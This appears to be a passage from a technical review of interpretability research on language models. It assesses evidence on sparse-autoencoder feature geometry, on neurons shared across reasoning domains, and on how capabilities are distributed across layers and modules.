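A feature's interpretability is also only weak evidence that its direction is meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with baselines with feature directions or activation patterns restricted to random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary SAEs 0.90.

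SAE training can also change the angles between features directly. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of feature 1 at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 3, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. The simplest SAE measures the strength of feature 1 by projecting the vector onto feature 1's direction, which gives 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 instead of 2. If the two features are often active together, in varying proportions, this SAE can remove the error only by making their directions perpendicular.

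Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, prove a general version of this result and report the same tendency in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. Unlike the simplest kind, most SAEs can leave the overlap in place, either by subtracting a constant or by detecting a feature with a different direction from the one they use to rebuild the activation. The angles therefore depend partly on the design of the SAE. But the tendency pushes apart features that are active on the same token, so it would weaken the pattern that Li and colleagues found rather than create it.

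Li and colleagues report another sign that the dictionary adds structure of its own. Variance is spread less evenly across the main axes of the feature directions than across those of the model's activations. In layer 12, the variance of the feature directions falls roughly as the axis's rank to the power −0.47, so the 100th axis has about one-ninth the variance of the first. The variance of the activations falls much more slowly. The cause is unknown, and the two spreads aren't directly comparable, because each feature counts once in the dictionary, however rarely it is active.

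### Disagreement between random seeds

If the directions are properties of the model, SAEs that differ only in their random starting values should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that such SAEs, trained on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with fewer features, and those trained on smaller models, tended to share more.

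Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features differ between SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features had matches in either nearly every SAE or almost none, and the second group was smaller.

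| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other SAEs with a match | At least 95% | At most 5% |
| Average share of tokens on which a feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a substring | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Automatic explanations that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |

The unstable features mattered little to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency.

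The individual unstable features changed with the seed, but they occupied a similar part of the space each time. Their directions effectively filled about 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for the stable features. A classifier trained on one SAE to recognise unstable features by their direction worked almost as well on another.

A broad region can therefore be reproducible even if the features in it are not. Claims about which features are nearest neighbours are less secure, particularly for features that detect punctuation or fragments of words. These features may also appear to cluster only because they are confined to fewer dimensions. Running a locality test with several seeds, first on all features and then on only the stable ones, would show how much the result depends on the unstable features.

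### Why superposition alone doesn't predict clusters

Superposition is the packing of more features into a space than it has dimensions. In its simplest form, features overlap only because there isn't enough room to put them all at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks in which all features were independent, equally important and equally rare, and found that their directions spread out evenly, like the corners of a regular solid. This arrangement gives no reason for features with related meanings, such as Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, to point in similar directions. The paper also notes that correlations between features change the geometry and can even merge two features into one, but it offers no general theory of how this happens.

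Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, uses a thought experiment to illustrate what the superposition hypothesis leaves unexplained. Suppose you know what every feature in a model means and when it is active, and you build a copy of the activation space by placing the feature directions wherever they fit at nearly right angles to each other. If superposition were the whole explanation, the copy would have lost nothing important.

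Mendel argues that a random arrangement of feature directions would lose a great deal. In real models, features for the days of the week lie on a circle in the right order, which a random arrangement wouldn't reproduce. He also argues that if the descriptions of the features captured everything important, UMAP maps of their directions would look random, whereas real maps are full of structure. This is weaker evidence than the circle, because UMAP can show structure that isn't there, while the order of the days was known in advance.

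He also questions whether the clusters are real parts of the model. If the distance between two sentences in a space always matched the difference in their meanings, sentences about blue boats would be near sentences about other boats and near sentences about other blue things. A clustering program would find groups in this space, even though it has no separate compartment for boats. On this view, a code and mathematics lobe could result from a space organised by meaning, and the boundary around it could come from the clustering program.

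### Correlated features that support each other

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose a cause for some of these patterns. They trained a small network to compress and then recover lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The vocabulary had 10,000 words and the network had far fewer dimensions, so the words' representations had to overlap. They didn't need an SAE because each word is a known feature with a known direction.

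The network estimates whether word $i$ is present as

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, $w_i$ is its direction and $b_i$ is a constant. The sum is interference from other words. In the standard account of superposition it is noise, which the network reduces by keeping directions far apart and by using a negative $b_i$ to cancel what remains.

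Interference can help when words are correlated. In a made-up example, "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.5 and a constant of −0.4, and its dot product with each of "December", "snow" and "carol" is 0.2. If "Christmas" appears alone, the network's estimate for it is only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, but if all four words appear, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7. If only "December" appears, the sum is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into zero. The network makes better use of a short vector by placing it near the vectors of words that tend to appear with it.

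Using the correlations between words also keeps the weights small. Storing 10,000 words by the standard method needs a total squared length of about 10,000, while using the correlations in 200 dimensions needs about 200. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, should therefore favour clusters. In the experiments, related words formed distinct groups with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800. Adding weight decay at 800 dimensions made the groups distinct again. Prieto and colleagues show these groups on UMAP maps, so the caution about such maps applies here.

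Their other evidence doesn't rely on UMAP. January appears in the same passages as February and December more often than in the same passages as August, and the learned directions for the months formed a circle in calendar order. In 81% of passages that mention the Beatles, the surrounding words improved the network's estimate of whether "Beatles" was present.

This explanation fits the lobe result well. Li and colleagues found that features active in the same passages have similar directions, as expected if a network arranges features by their co-occurrence in text. If this explanation is right, mathematics and code features are close because people write the two together and in similar notation. But this small network only has to recover a list of words, while a language model has to predict the next token. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out much of what a language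 model represents.

Correlation can't explain all such geometry either. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities tended to occur together. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because the task required their coordinates.

### Several features along one curve

The cities illustrate a different way features can end up close together. A model may represent a concept as a manifold, which is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. If it represents temperature as a curve, an SAE may use one feature for cold, another for mild and another for hot, each covering a stretch of the curve. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this tiling, and they found approximate examples for temperature, age, colour and the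 days of the week in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B.

An SAE could instead represent the whole shape with a small set of features that are all active together. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two solutions and often use many redundant features for the same part of the shape.

Tiling makes neighbouring features similar by construction. If 12 features cover a circle evenly, adjacent ones are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.87. With 24 features, the angle is 15 degrees and the cosine is 0.97. A larger dictionary can therefore make the features look more tightly grouped even though the circle in the model hasn't changed. Tiling may cause some feature splitting. It may also explain some disagreement between seeds, because there are many equally good ways to divide a curve. But many of the unstable features in GPT-2 detect word fragments and punctuation, which don't obviously belong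 to any smooth quantity.

If a network places correlated features together, features with similar directions should tend to be active together. If those features instead tile a range of values, they should rarely be active on the same token, since a temperature can't be both 5 and 25 degrees. Li and colleagues measured co-activation in blocks of 256 tokens, which can't distinguish these cases because one weather report may mention both temperatures. Measuring co-activation for the same features by token and by block would help distinguish them.

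Similar directions are also not enough to show that a manifold exists. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by direction alone could miss the manifolds, so they looked for groups of features whose activations had unusually strong positive or negative relations to each other.

### What similar directions mean for later layers

A neuron in a later layer multiplies each entry of the activation vector by the matching incoming weight and sums the results. Suppose features A and B have unit directions with a cosine of 0.8, and a neuron's weight vector equals A's direction. Feature A at strength 1 contributes 1.0 to the neuron's sum, and feature B at the same strength contributes 0.8. Unless training has separated them, anything that responds to A will also respond to B.

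A network can separate two features even when their directions are similar. If A and B are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, a neuron with weights A and a bias of −0.8 has an activation of 0.2 for A alone and zero for B alone. With weights A − 0.8B and no bias, the activation is 0.36 for A and zero for B, though the signal for A is weaker than the 1 it would produce with weights A and no bias. Two features at right angles can also have the same effect on a neuron if its weights are the sum of their directions. The angle between two features makes it easier or harder to treat them alike, but the weights of later layers determine whether the model does so.

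How often the features are active together also matters. Costa and Tolooshams define the effective interference between two features as the cosine between their directions, times how often both are active, times the average product of their activations when both are active. The made-up pairs below all have an average product of 4 when both features are active.

| Angle | Cosine | Tokens with both active | Effective interference |
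|---|---|---|---|
| 26° | 0.90 | None | 0 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 87° | 0.05 | 20% | 0.04 |

The pair with the most similar directions never interacts, while the pair that interacts most is almost at right angles. The interaction measure describes how features combine in the SAE's reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't by itself show an effect on the model's behaviour.

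Interventions have shown in two cases that the geometry affects what a network does. In the network that had learned the map of American cities, Prieto and colleagues removed everything except the directions for the coordinates, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 93.2%. Removing just those directions lowered it to 22.4%. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

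A similar experiment on the code and mathematics lobe would remove the directions its features share, then compare the damage to coding and mathematical ability with the damage from removing other directions that carry as much variance. Li and colleagues measured where features point and when they are active, so their results do not show whether the model uses the same neurons to write code and solve equations.

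## Whether related tasks depend on the same neurons

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compares 46 tasks in six models and reports that the models use some of the same neurons to predict what a computer program prints and to do arithmetic. It concludes that the models handle language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning with largely distinct sets of neurons, much as the human brain handles them with distinct networks. Other researchers have found weaker boundaries between these sets, partly because of their choice of units, tasks and cutoffs.

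### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The study assigns each task to a domain according to the brain network thought to support it in people. Every task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers:

| Domain | Tasks | Original and answer | Altered version and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The actresses": stand | "The actress": stands |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129: 3 | 130 − 129: 1 |
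| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck in a bath: floats | A heavy iron chain in a pool: sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition: joyful | Ali lost the competition: sad |

The formal reasoning domain combines nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and simple algorithms, because the same brain network responds to all three kinds. According to the study, many of the 46 tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so their assignment to domains is partly hypothetical.

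The models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from four families. For each model, the study kept only the pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly. It dropped any task where fewer than 60% of the pairs met this standard; guessing would give 25%. It then scored every neuron at the last token before the answer, using attribution patching. Each task's set is the top 0.1% of neurons, counting only those that support the correct answer. This comes to 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

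### Overlap within and across domains

The average overlaps given earlier, 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains, are Jaccard coefficients. If each task has a set of 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain typically share about 460, less than a quarter of each set, and two tasks in different domains share about 120. In a network of 2 million neurons, two random sets of that size would share only 2 on average, or 10 if both came from the same fifth of the layers.

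Language is the most separate domain, as a language task and a reasoning task overlap by only 1.0% on average. The study's figures for each domain imply that two tasks from different kinds of reasoning overlap by about 4.4%, so the three kinds of reasoning are less separate from one another than the overall average suggests.

The within-domain average depends heavily on formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks account for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the average would be about 11%.

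The study also grouped the tasks without using the domain labels. It linked each task to the five it overlapped with most, then divided the tasks into four clusters. The clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 means the groupings are identical and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Because the study fixed the number of clusters at four, the result shows that the domains are a good way to divide the tasks into four groups, but not that the tasks naturally form four groups.

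In all six models, within-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times cross-domain overlap. The pairs of tasks that overlapped most were largely the same across models.

These results show that tasks share neurons, but not that those neurons sit close together. The study reports distance only as depth, and the neurons for each domain lie at largely the same depths, except that language neurons are also common in early layers. A researcher could test for locality by checking whether arithmetic neurons in one layer connect more strongly to arithmetic neurons in later layers than to equally important social-reasoning neurons.

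### Ablation within and across domains

Attribution scores are estimates, so the study also changed the neurons' activations directly. For every pair of tasks, it tested how the neurons selected for one task (the source) affected the other (the target).

Suppose the source is addition and the target is division. The model receives "666 / 18 =" (answer 37), but its addition neurons get the activations they would have for "486 / 18 =" (answer 27). If the model then gets the answer wrong, some of the addition neurons also carry information that it uses for division. The study did not test neurons on the same task used to select them, where an effect would be expected.

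This intervention lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
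| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The social result is the weakest. The difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Social tasks also lost 3.7 points when the study ablated neurons from other domains, nearly half the loss from ablating social neurons. Formal reasoning again raises the overall average, which would be about 19 points if each domain counted equally.

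The size of the losses also depends on the method. Replacing neurons' activations with those from the altered prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, while setting the activations to zero or to their average only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain loss for formal reasoning was 32.9 points with the altered activations, 8.0 with average activations and 6.2 with zeros. For physical reasoning, the losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points respectively.

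Cross-domain losses were even smaller, at most 1.3 points whether the neurons were set to their average values or to zero, so the effect still differs between domains. But a model that loses 6 to 8 points without these neurons can still do most of the formal tasks. The selected neurons carry domain-specific information, but the domain's tasks also rely on other neurons.

In one example, the study asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote correct English but reached wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead. This is a single question, and the study set 5% of the neurons to zero instead of 0.1% to make the effects visible.

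### A model that can't do the tasks

The tasks themselves might produce this pattern, regardless of how the model processes them. To check, the study repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs but for only 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. It scored below chance in those domains because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

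In GPT-2, the neurons used for tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as those used for tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio was 1.6 and only borderline significant (p = 0.05). GPT-2 therefore separates language from the other domains but hardly separates the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that clear separation between all the domains depends on a model being able to do the tasks.

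The difference between within-domain and cross-domain overlap is 0.37 standard deviations in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so GPT-2's effect is about half the size of the weakest effect in a large model. The study's supplement overstates this contrast by describing GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than that in any large model. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's difference falls to 0.17.

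Besides being less able, GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and has not been trained to follow instructions. If it barely responds differently to the two versions of a prompt, its attribution scores may also be mostly noise. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a closer comparison.

### Similar prompts and shared formats

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. The study therefore measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, and clustered the tasks by each measure:

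| Basis for clustering | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| SBERT, a model that compares the meanings of sentences | 0.39 |
| GloVe, a set of vectors for word meanings | 0.36 |
| TF-IDF, which compares word counts and gives rare words more weight | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors for tokens | 0.04 |

None of the measures of prompt similarity recovers the domains as well as the neurons do. The study used regression to estimate how much more two tasks in the same domain overlap than two in different domains when their prompts are equally similar. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for any measure except SBERT, and only 0.14, though still statistically significant, after controlling for SBERT.

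Much of the domain effect is therefore associated with similarity in meaning. The effect may still be real, because tasks that need the same reasoning tend to be about similar things, and controlling for similarity may remove some of the real effect. But the overlap figures are weaker evidence than they appear for neurons that serve a type of reasoning regardless of topic.

Prompt format is harder to rule out as a cause of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two solved examples and then asks for a label such as "floats" or "sinks". Three social tasks use a similar template. The study scored neurons at the last token before the answer, so some shared neurons may help the model copy the right kind of label from the examples. Measures of word or meaning similarity may not capture this effect well. Asking the same buoyancy questions in several formats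 would show how much of the overlap depends on the template.

There is direct evidence that answer formats can create overlap. In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-2-7B that mattered for multiple-choice questions in six school subjects. Some neurons appeared in the sets for many unrelated questions, and case studies linked these neurons to option letters such as "A" or to common words such as "the".

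Chen and colleagues gave less weight to a neuron the more questions it appeared in, and removed the most common neurons altogether. With those removed, suppressing a question's neurons affected that question 5.6 times as much as questions from other fields, compared with 1.8 times when the common neurons were left in. The 46-task study has no such step, so part of its 3.0% cross-domain overlap may come from neurons that help produce any kind of answer.

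### Formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues found a much less distinct boundary around language. They compared "formal" tasks, which are about the form of language, with "functional" tasks, which use language to do something else. Formal tasks include subject-verb agreement and forming the plurals of invented words, but not logic or arithmetic. Functional tasks include naming a country's capital and remembering which box contains an apple.

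They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they used the 85% threshold described earlier to select a circuit, which is a set of connections between attention heads and neuron blocks. The median Jaccard overlap was 15% between two formal tasks, 11% between two functional tasks, and 11% between a formal and a functional task. Formal tasks therefore overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional tasks, and clustering the tasks by overlap did not separate the two types.

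Nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance, which is about 0.6% for circuits the size of the agreement and object-colour circuits. The colour circuit is more than four times as large as the agreement circuit, so their Jaccard coefficient would be only 24% even if the colour circuit contained the whole agreement circuit.

The strongest overlaps were between very similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an overlap of 43%. Three tasks that require tracking people or objects had an average overlap of 27%. Hanna and colleagues tested arithmetic written in symbols in one model and found no especially high overlap with a task about which of two years is later, although both involve numbers.

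Every circuit included all of the model's neuron blocks, and most of the connections that all circuits shared ran from one block to another. These connections spanned the model's whole depth, so they are not just an early input-processing stage. Excluding them at least halved the circuits' size but lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

Overlap counts every connection equally, even though some matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured how well one task's circuit can perform another task. They ran the model on the second task but replaced all activity outside the first task's circuit with activity from an altered prompt. The score, called cross-task faithfulness, is

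$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the performance of the intact model, $m_\emptyset$ is its performance when all the activity comes from the altered prompt, and $m_C$ is its performance with only the circuit intact. If these are 0.8, −0.6 and −0.25, for example, $F$ is 0.35/1.4, or 0.25, so the circuit recovers a quarter of the performance.

The median score was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. It was 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task supplied the circuit. Clustering by these scores put all the formal tasks in a group of their own. The separation was even clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole heads and blocks, or from single coordinates of their outputs, instead of from connections.

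The published version of the study concludes that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them (Hanna and colleagues). But the scores are low in absolute terms. With a median of 0.11, a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

### Theory of mind and pragmatics

The evidence on social reasoning is harder to interpret. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or feels. Pragmatics is the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony.

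Across 48 models, accuracy on theory of mind tasks had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on pragmatics tasks. A model's theory of mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language ability did, which suggests that the correlation is not only due to better models being better at both.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used localizers to select units in 20 models. They wrote 1,400 short stories with help from GPT-5, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used ten on each side of a contrast. Some of Tsvilodub and colleagues' contrasts are very closely matched. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. The question in one version is what Ben believes about Nora, and in the other it is how much money he ends up with.

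They zeroed up to 1% of the units and, as a control, zeroed the same number of units that responded most similarly to the two versions. On the scale of their regression, removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. These losses were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from removing the control units, so most of the loss did not depend on which units they removed. If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for this type of regression, a drop of 0.06 would lower an accuracy of 60% by about 1.5 percentage points.

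The extra damage was statistically credible, but it came mainly from the localizers based on false beliefs and on games like Nora's. The localizer for communicative intent, the closest to pragmatics, did not produce the expected effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues also couldn't show that removing theory-of-mind units harmed pragmatics more than it harmed general language ability.

In selected models, removing theory-of-mind units harmed entity tracking (such as remembering which object is in which box) about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics, and had a less consistent effect on other tasks. False-belief stories also require entity tracking. If Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer, the model has to track the keys to work out where Tom will look. The units may therefore be shared because social tasks involve remembering who has what and where, rather than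 because the model has a dedicated system for reasoning about minds.

### Skills that share neurons for no apparent reason

Unrelated tasks can also share neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) asked whether pruning the neurons for unwanted skills can turn a general network into a specialised one. They began with small networks and an artificial task that let them control exactly how skills were related.

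Each input has 6 control bits followed by 18 task bits. Each control bit has its own three task bits, and when it is on, the network must determine whether the number of 1s among those three is odd or even. If control bits 0, 1 and 2 are all on, the answer depends on nine task bits. The networks learned this nine-bit skill and a similar one for control bits 3, 4 and 5. The two skills share no task bits, so neither helps with the other.

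Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least for the first skill, pruning as many as they could while a short retraining still restored 98% accuracy on it. In many networks, a little retraining also partly restored the second skill. The retraining was too short to learn a nine-bit skill from scratch, so some of the second skill's mechanism must have survived in the neurons kept for the first. Some neurons mattered for most of the subtasks in both families. The skills were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others, and in some networks pruning removed the second skill completely.

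A change in training could separate them. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks further on the first skill with a group lasso penalty, which adds up the length of each neuron's weight vector:

$$R = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here $g$ is a neuron and the $\theta_i$ are its weights. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty. Two neurons that equally share the same total squared weight of 25 add about 7.1 together. The penalty therefore favours a few strong neurons over many weak ones. After this training, pruning could remove more neurons without losing the first skill, and no level of pruning could recover the second.

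Two skills can therefore share a neuron without being related. Ordinary training did not push these networks to use separate neurons for the two skills, and whether they did was partly chance. The small networks learned both skills despite the shared neurons, which complicates the explanation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that models separate types of reasoning to prevent interference between them. Interference might matter more, though, in a model with many thousands of skills.

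Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, to specialise it in Python code. Removing the parts with the lowest attribution scores did less damage at first than removing random parts, but the difference disappeared after retraining. In one comparison, they removed half the neurons and 20% of the coordinates of the shared activation vector. By the time retraining had returned the model pruned by attribution to its original error on Python, the randomly pruned model had almost the same error. They conclude that the model has no clear division into Python and non-Python neurons, at least none that they can find with their attribution scores.

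I think this is weaker evidence against specialisation than it looks. The attribution scores correlated well with the true effects of ablation for neurons (0.80 on a logarithmic scale) but hardly at all for coordinates of the activation vector (0.05), so the attribution-based pruning of coordinates was close to random. Retraining can also rebuild a skill in whatever neurons remain. And because Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned language models only on Python, the results don't show whether other abilities survived.

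### How far the studies agree

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the cutoff. The 46-task study repeated its overlap analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons:

| Share of neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
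| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The separation is strongest among the few most important neurons and fades as the sets grow, partly because larger sets overlap more by chance. At 5%, the ratio of 1.4 is about the same as in Hanna and colleagues' results (15% to 11%). They chose circuits large enough to recover most of the model's performance, so their circuits also include many less important parts. Michaud and colleagues kept half of Llama's neurons in the comparison above, compared with 0.1% in the main analysis of the 46 tasks. A model could easily have a small core of specialised neurons for code and still depend on a large, widely shared set of others.

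The size of the units also affects how much overlap a study finds. The two studies found similar overlap among language tasks (9.9% for neurons and 15% for connections), but differed more on the overlap between language and other tasks (1.0% and 11%). A neuron block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same connection between blocks but different neurons inside them. This would raise the overlap between unrelated tasks in Hanna and colleagues' circuits. Their results for smaller units don't show whether this explains the difference, because those circuits took up roughly a quarter of the model, and random sets of that size would overlap by 14%.

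The choice of tasks also affects the comparison. Hanna and colleagues' functional category includes recalling facts, comparing numbers and tracking objects, which would not all belong to one domain in the 46-task study. The 46 tasks include some that are closely related, such as the same type of sum written in digits and in words, and these raise the within-domain average.

The different interventions explain some of the remaining gap. Swapping in activations from an altered prompt shows which neurons carry the information that decides the answer. Setting neurons to zero shows what the model can't do without them, and pruning them and then retraining shows what it can't easily relearn. If other neurons carry the same information, a neuron can appear important when activations are swapped but not when it is zeroed or pruned.

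These differences don't resolve the disagreement about social reasoning. Social reasoning has the lowest within-domain overlap and the smallest ablation effect of the four domains, and Tsvilodub and colleagues' results suggest that some of its units also serve entity tracking. The 46 tasks don't include entity tracking, and adding it would show whether social tasks share more neurons with each other than with tasks that involve tracking ordinary objects.

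## How capabilities are distributed over layers and experts

Layers and experts are part of a network's architecture, whereas a clustering program can divide neurons into groups even if they don't function as groups. Researchers have asked whether related abilities sit in the same layers and, in mixture-of-experts models, whether each expert specialises in a different subject.

### Countries in early layers, relations in later ones

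To complete "The capital city of China is", a model has to combine a concept (China) with a relation (capital city). Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for the features that handle each part in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with 16,384 features for each layer. For each prompt, they built a graph in four steps:

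1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

They then identified the component for each country and relation, mainly by ablating components and seeing how the answer changed. Eight of the ten country components begin in the first layer. The component for China spans nearly all the layers, while the one for Nigeria is in the early and middle layers. Most relation components, such as those for capitals and currencies, cover only the last quarter to half of the network.

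The components affect the output. When Deng and colleagues suppressed one country's component and amplified another's, the model answered for the second country 96% of the time. Swapping relations worked 93% of the time. Using only the most influential feature for each country or relation lowered both figures to 83%. The method did much worse on verbs. Swapping the verb worked 48% of the time, and swapping the operation, such as past tense or antonym, worked 23% of the time.

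Where each component begins and ends is less certain. The SAEs describe the shared activation vector, and each layer only adds to that vector, so the China component may be information that stays in the vector rather than computation done in nearly every layer. The linking rule also favours long components, because in a short prompt, two features that are active only on the word "China" have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other texts.

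The country components start early, which is unsurprising because the country's name is in the prompt. But the relation components start late, even though the prompt names the relation too. This may be because choosing components by their effect on the answer favours late features that promote a type of answer, such as city names, over earlier ones that recognise the word "capital".

The pattern within relation components also depends on the task. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, a version of the study that covers only countries, reports that later features tend to have stronger effects. When Deng and colleagues tested more tasks, they found the same trend for past tense and first letters, but the opposite trend for capitalisation and the target language of a translation.

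### Modules that cannot overlap

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted neurons instead of SAE features. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to texts from seven categories, including mathematics, coding and translation. Their algorithm assigns every neuron and every text to one of $K$ modules, without using the category labels. It tries to maximise the product of a balance score, which penalises very small modules, and the average activation within modules:

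$$\xi = \frac{\sum_{k}\sum_{i \in U_k,\, j \in S_k} A_{ij}}{\sum_k |U_k|\,|S_k|}$$

Here $U_k$ and $S_k$ are the neurons and texts in module $k$, and $A_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s average activation size on text $j$, standardised for each neuron. The modules are called "decoupled" because no neuron belongs to two of them, but the algorithm enforces this, so it would be true even in a network where every neuron contributed to every task.

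The modules carry information about a text's subject. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only each module's average activation identified the category of new texts 74% of the time. Accuracy was 69% with modules from an ordinary clustering method and 14% with guessing.

Yu and colleagues also report a "clear function spatial arrangement", in which programming, mathematics and science modules always appear near each other. The arrangement appears in a two-dimensional plot with a dot for each neuron, coloured by module. They do not name the projection method, define a distance between modules or compare the arrangement with chance. If the positions came from the neurons' activations, dots of one colour would tend to cluster anyway, because the activations also determined the colours. Nearness between modules would then reflect co-activation, meaning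 that their neurons respond to similar texts. The plot needs the checks described earlier before it can support a claim about regions.

In the same model, neurons for different capabilities are most numerous at different depths. With ten modules, algorithmic programming neurons peak at layer 23, while mathematics and physics neurons peak at layers 15 and 32. Neurons for information retrieval and direct queries peak in layers 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues suggest that simple functions need only early layers and complex reasoning needs deeper ones. But another language model labelled each module from the texts that activated it most, and in the example with five modules it described one group as short, direct queries. Some early neurons may therefore respond to the length or opening words of a prompt rather than to information retrieval.

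### Why a shared layer is weak evidence

Every token passes through every layer, so unrelated tasks can use the same layers. In the 46-task study, different domains had different neurons, but at largely the same depths.

Units in the same layer don't necessarily work together, and may be alternatives that never interact. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connection, so a neuron that identifies a country and one that uses that information to find the capital have to be in different layers.

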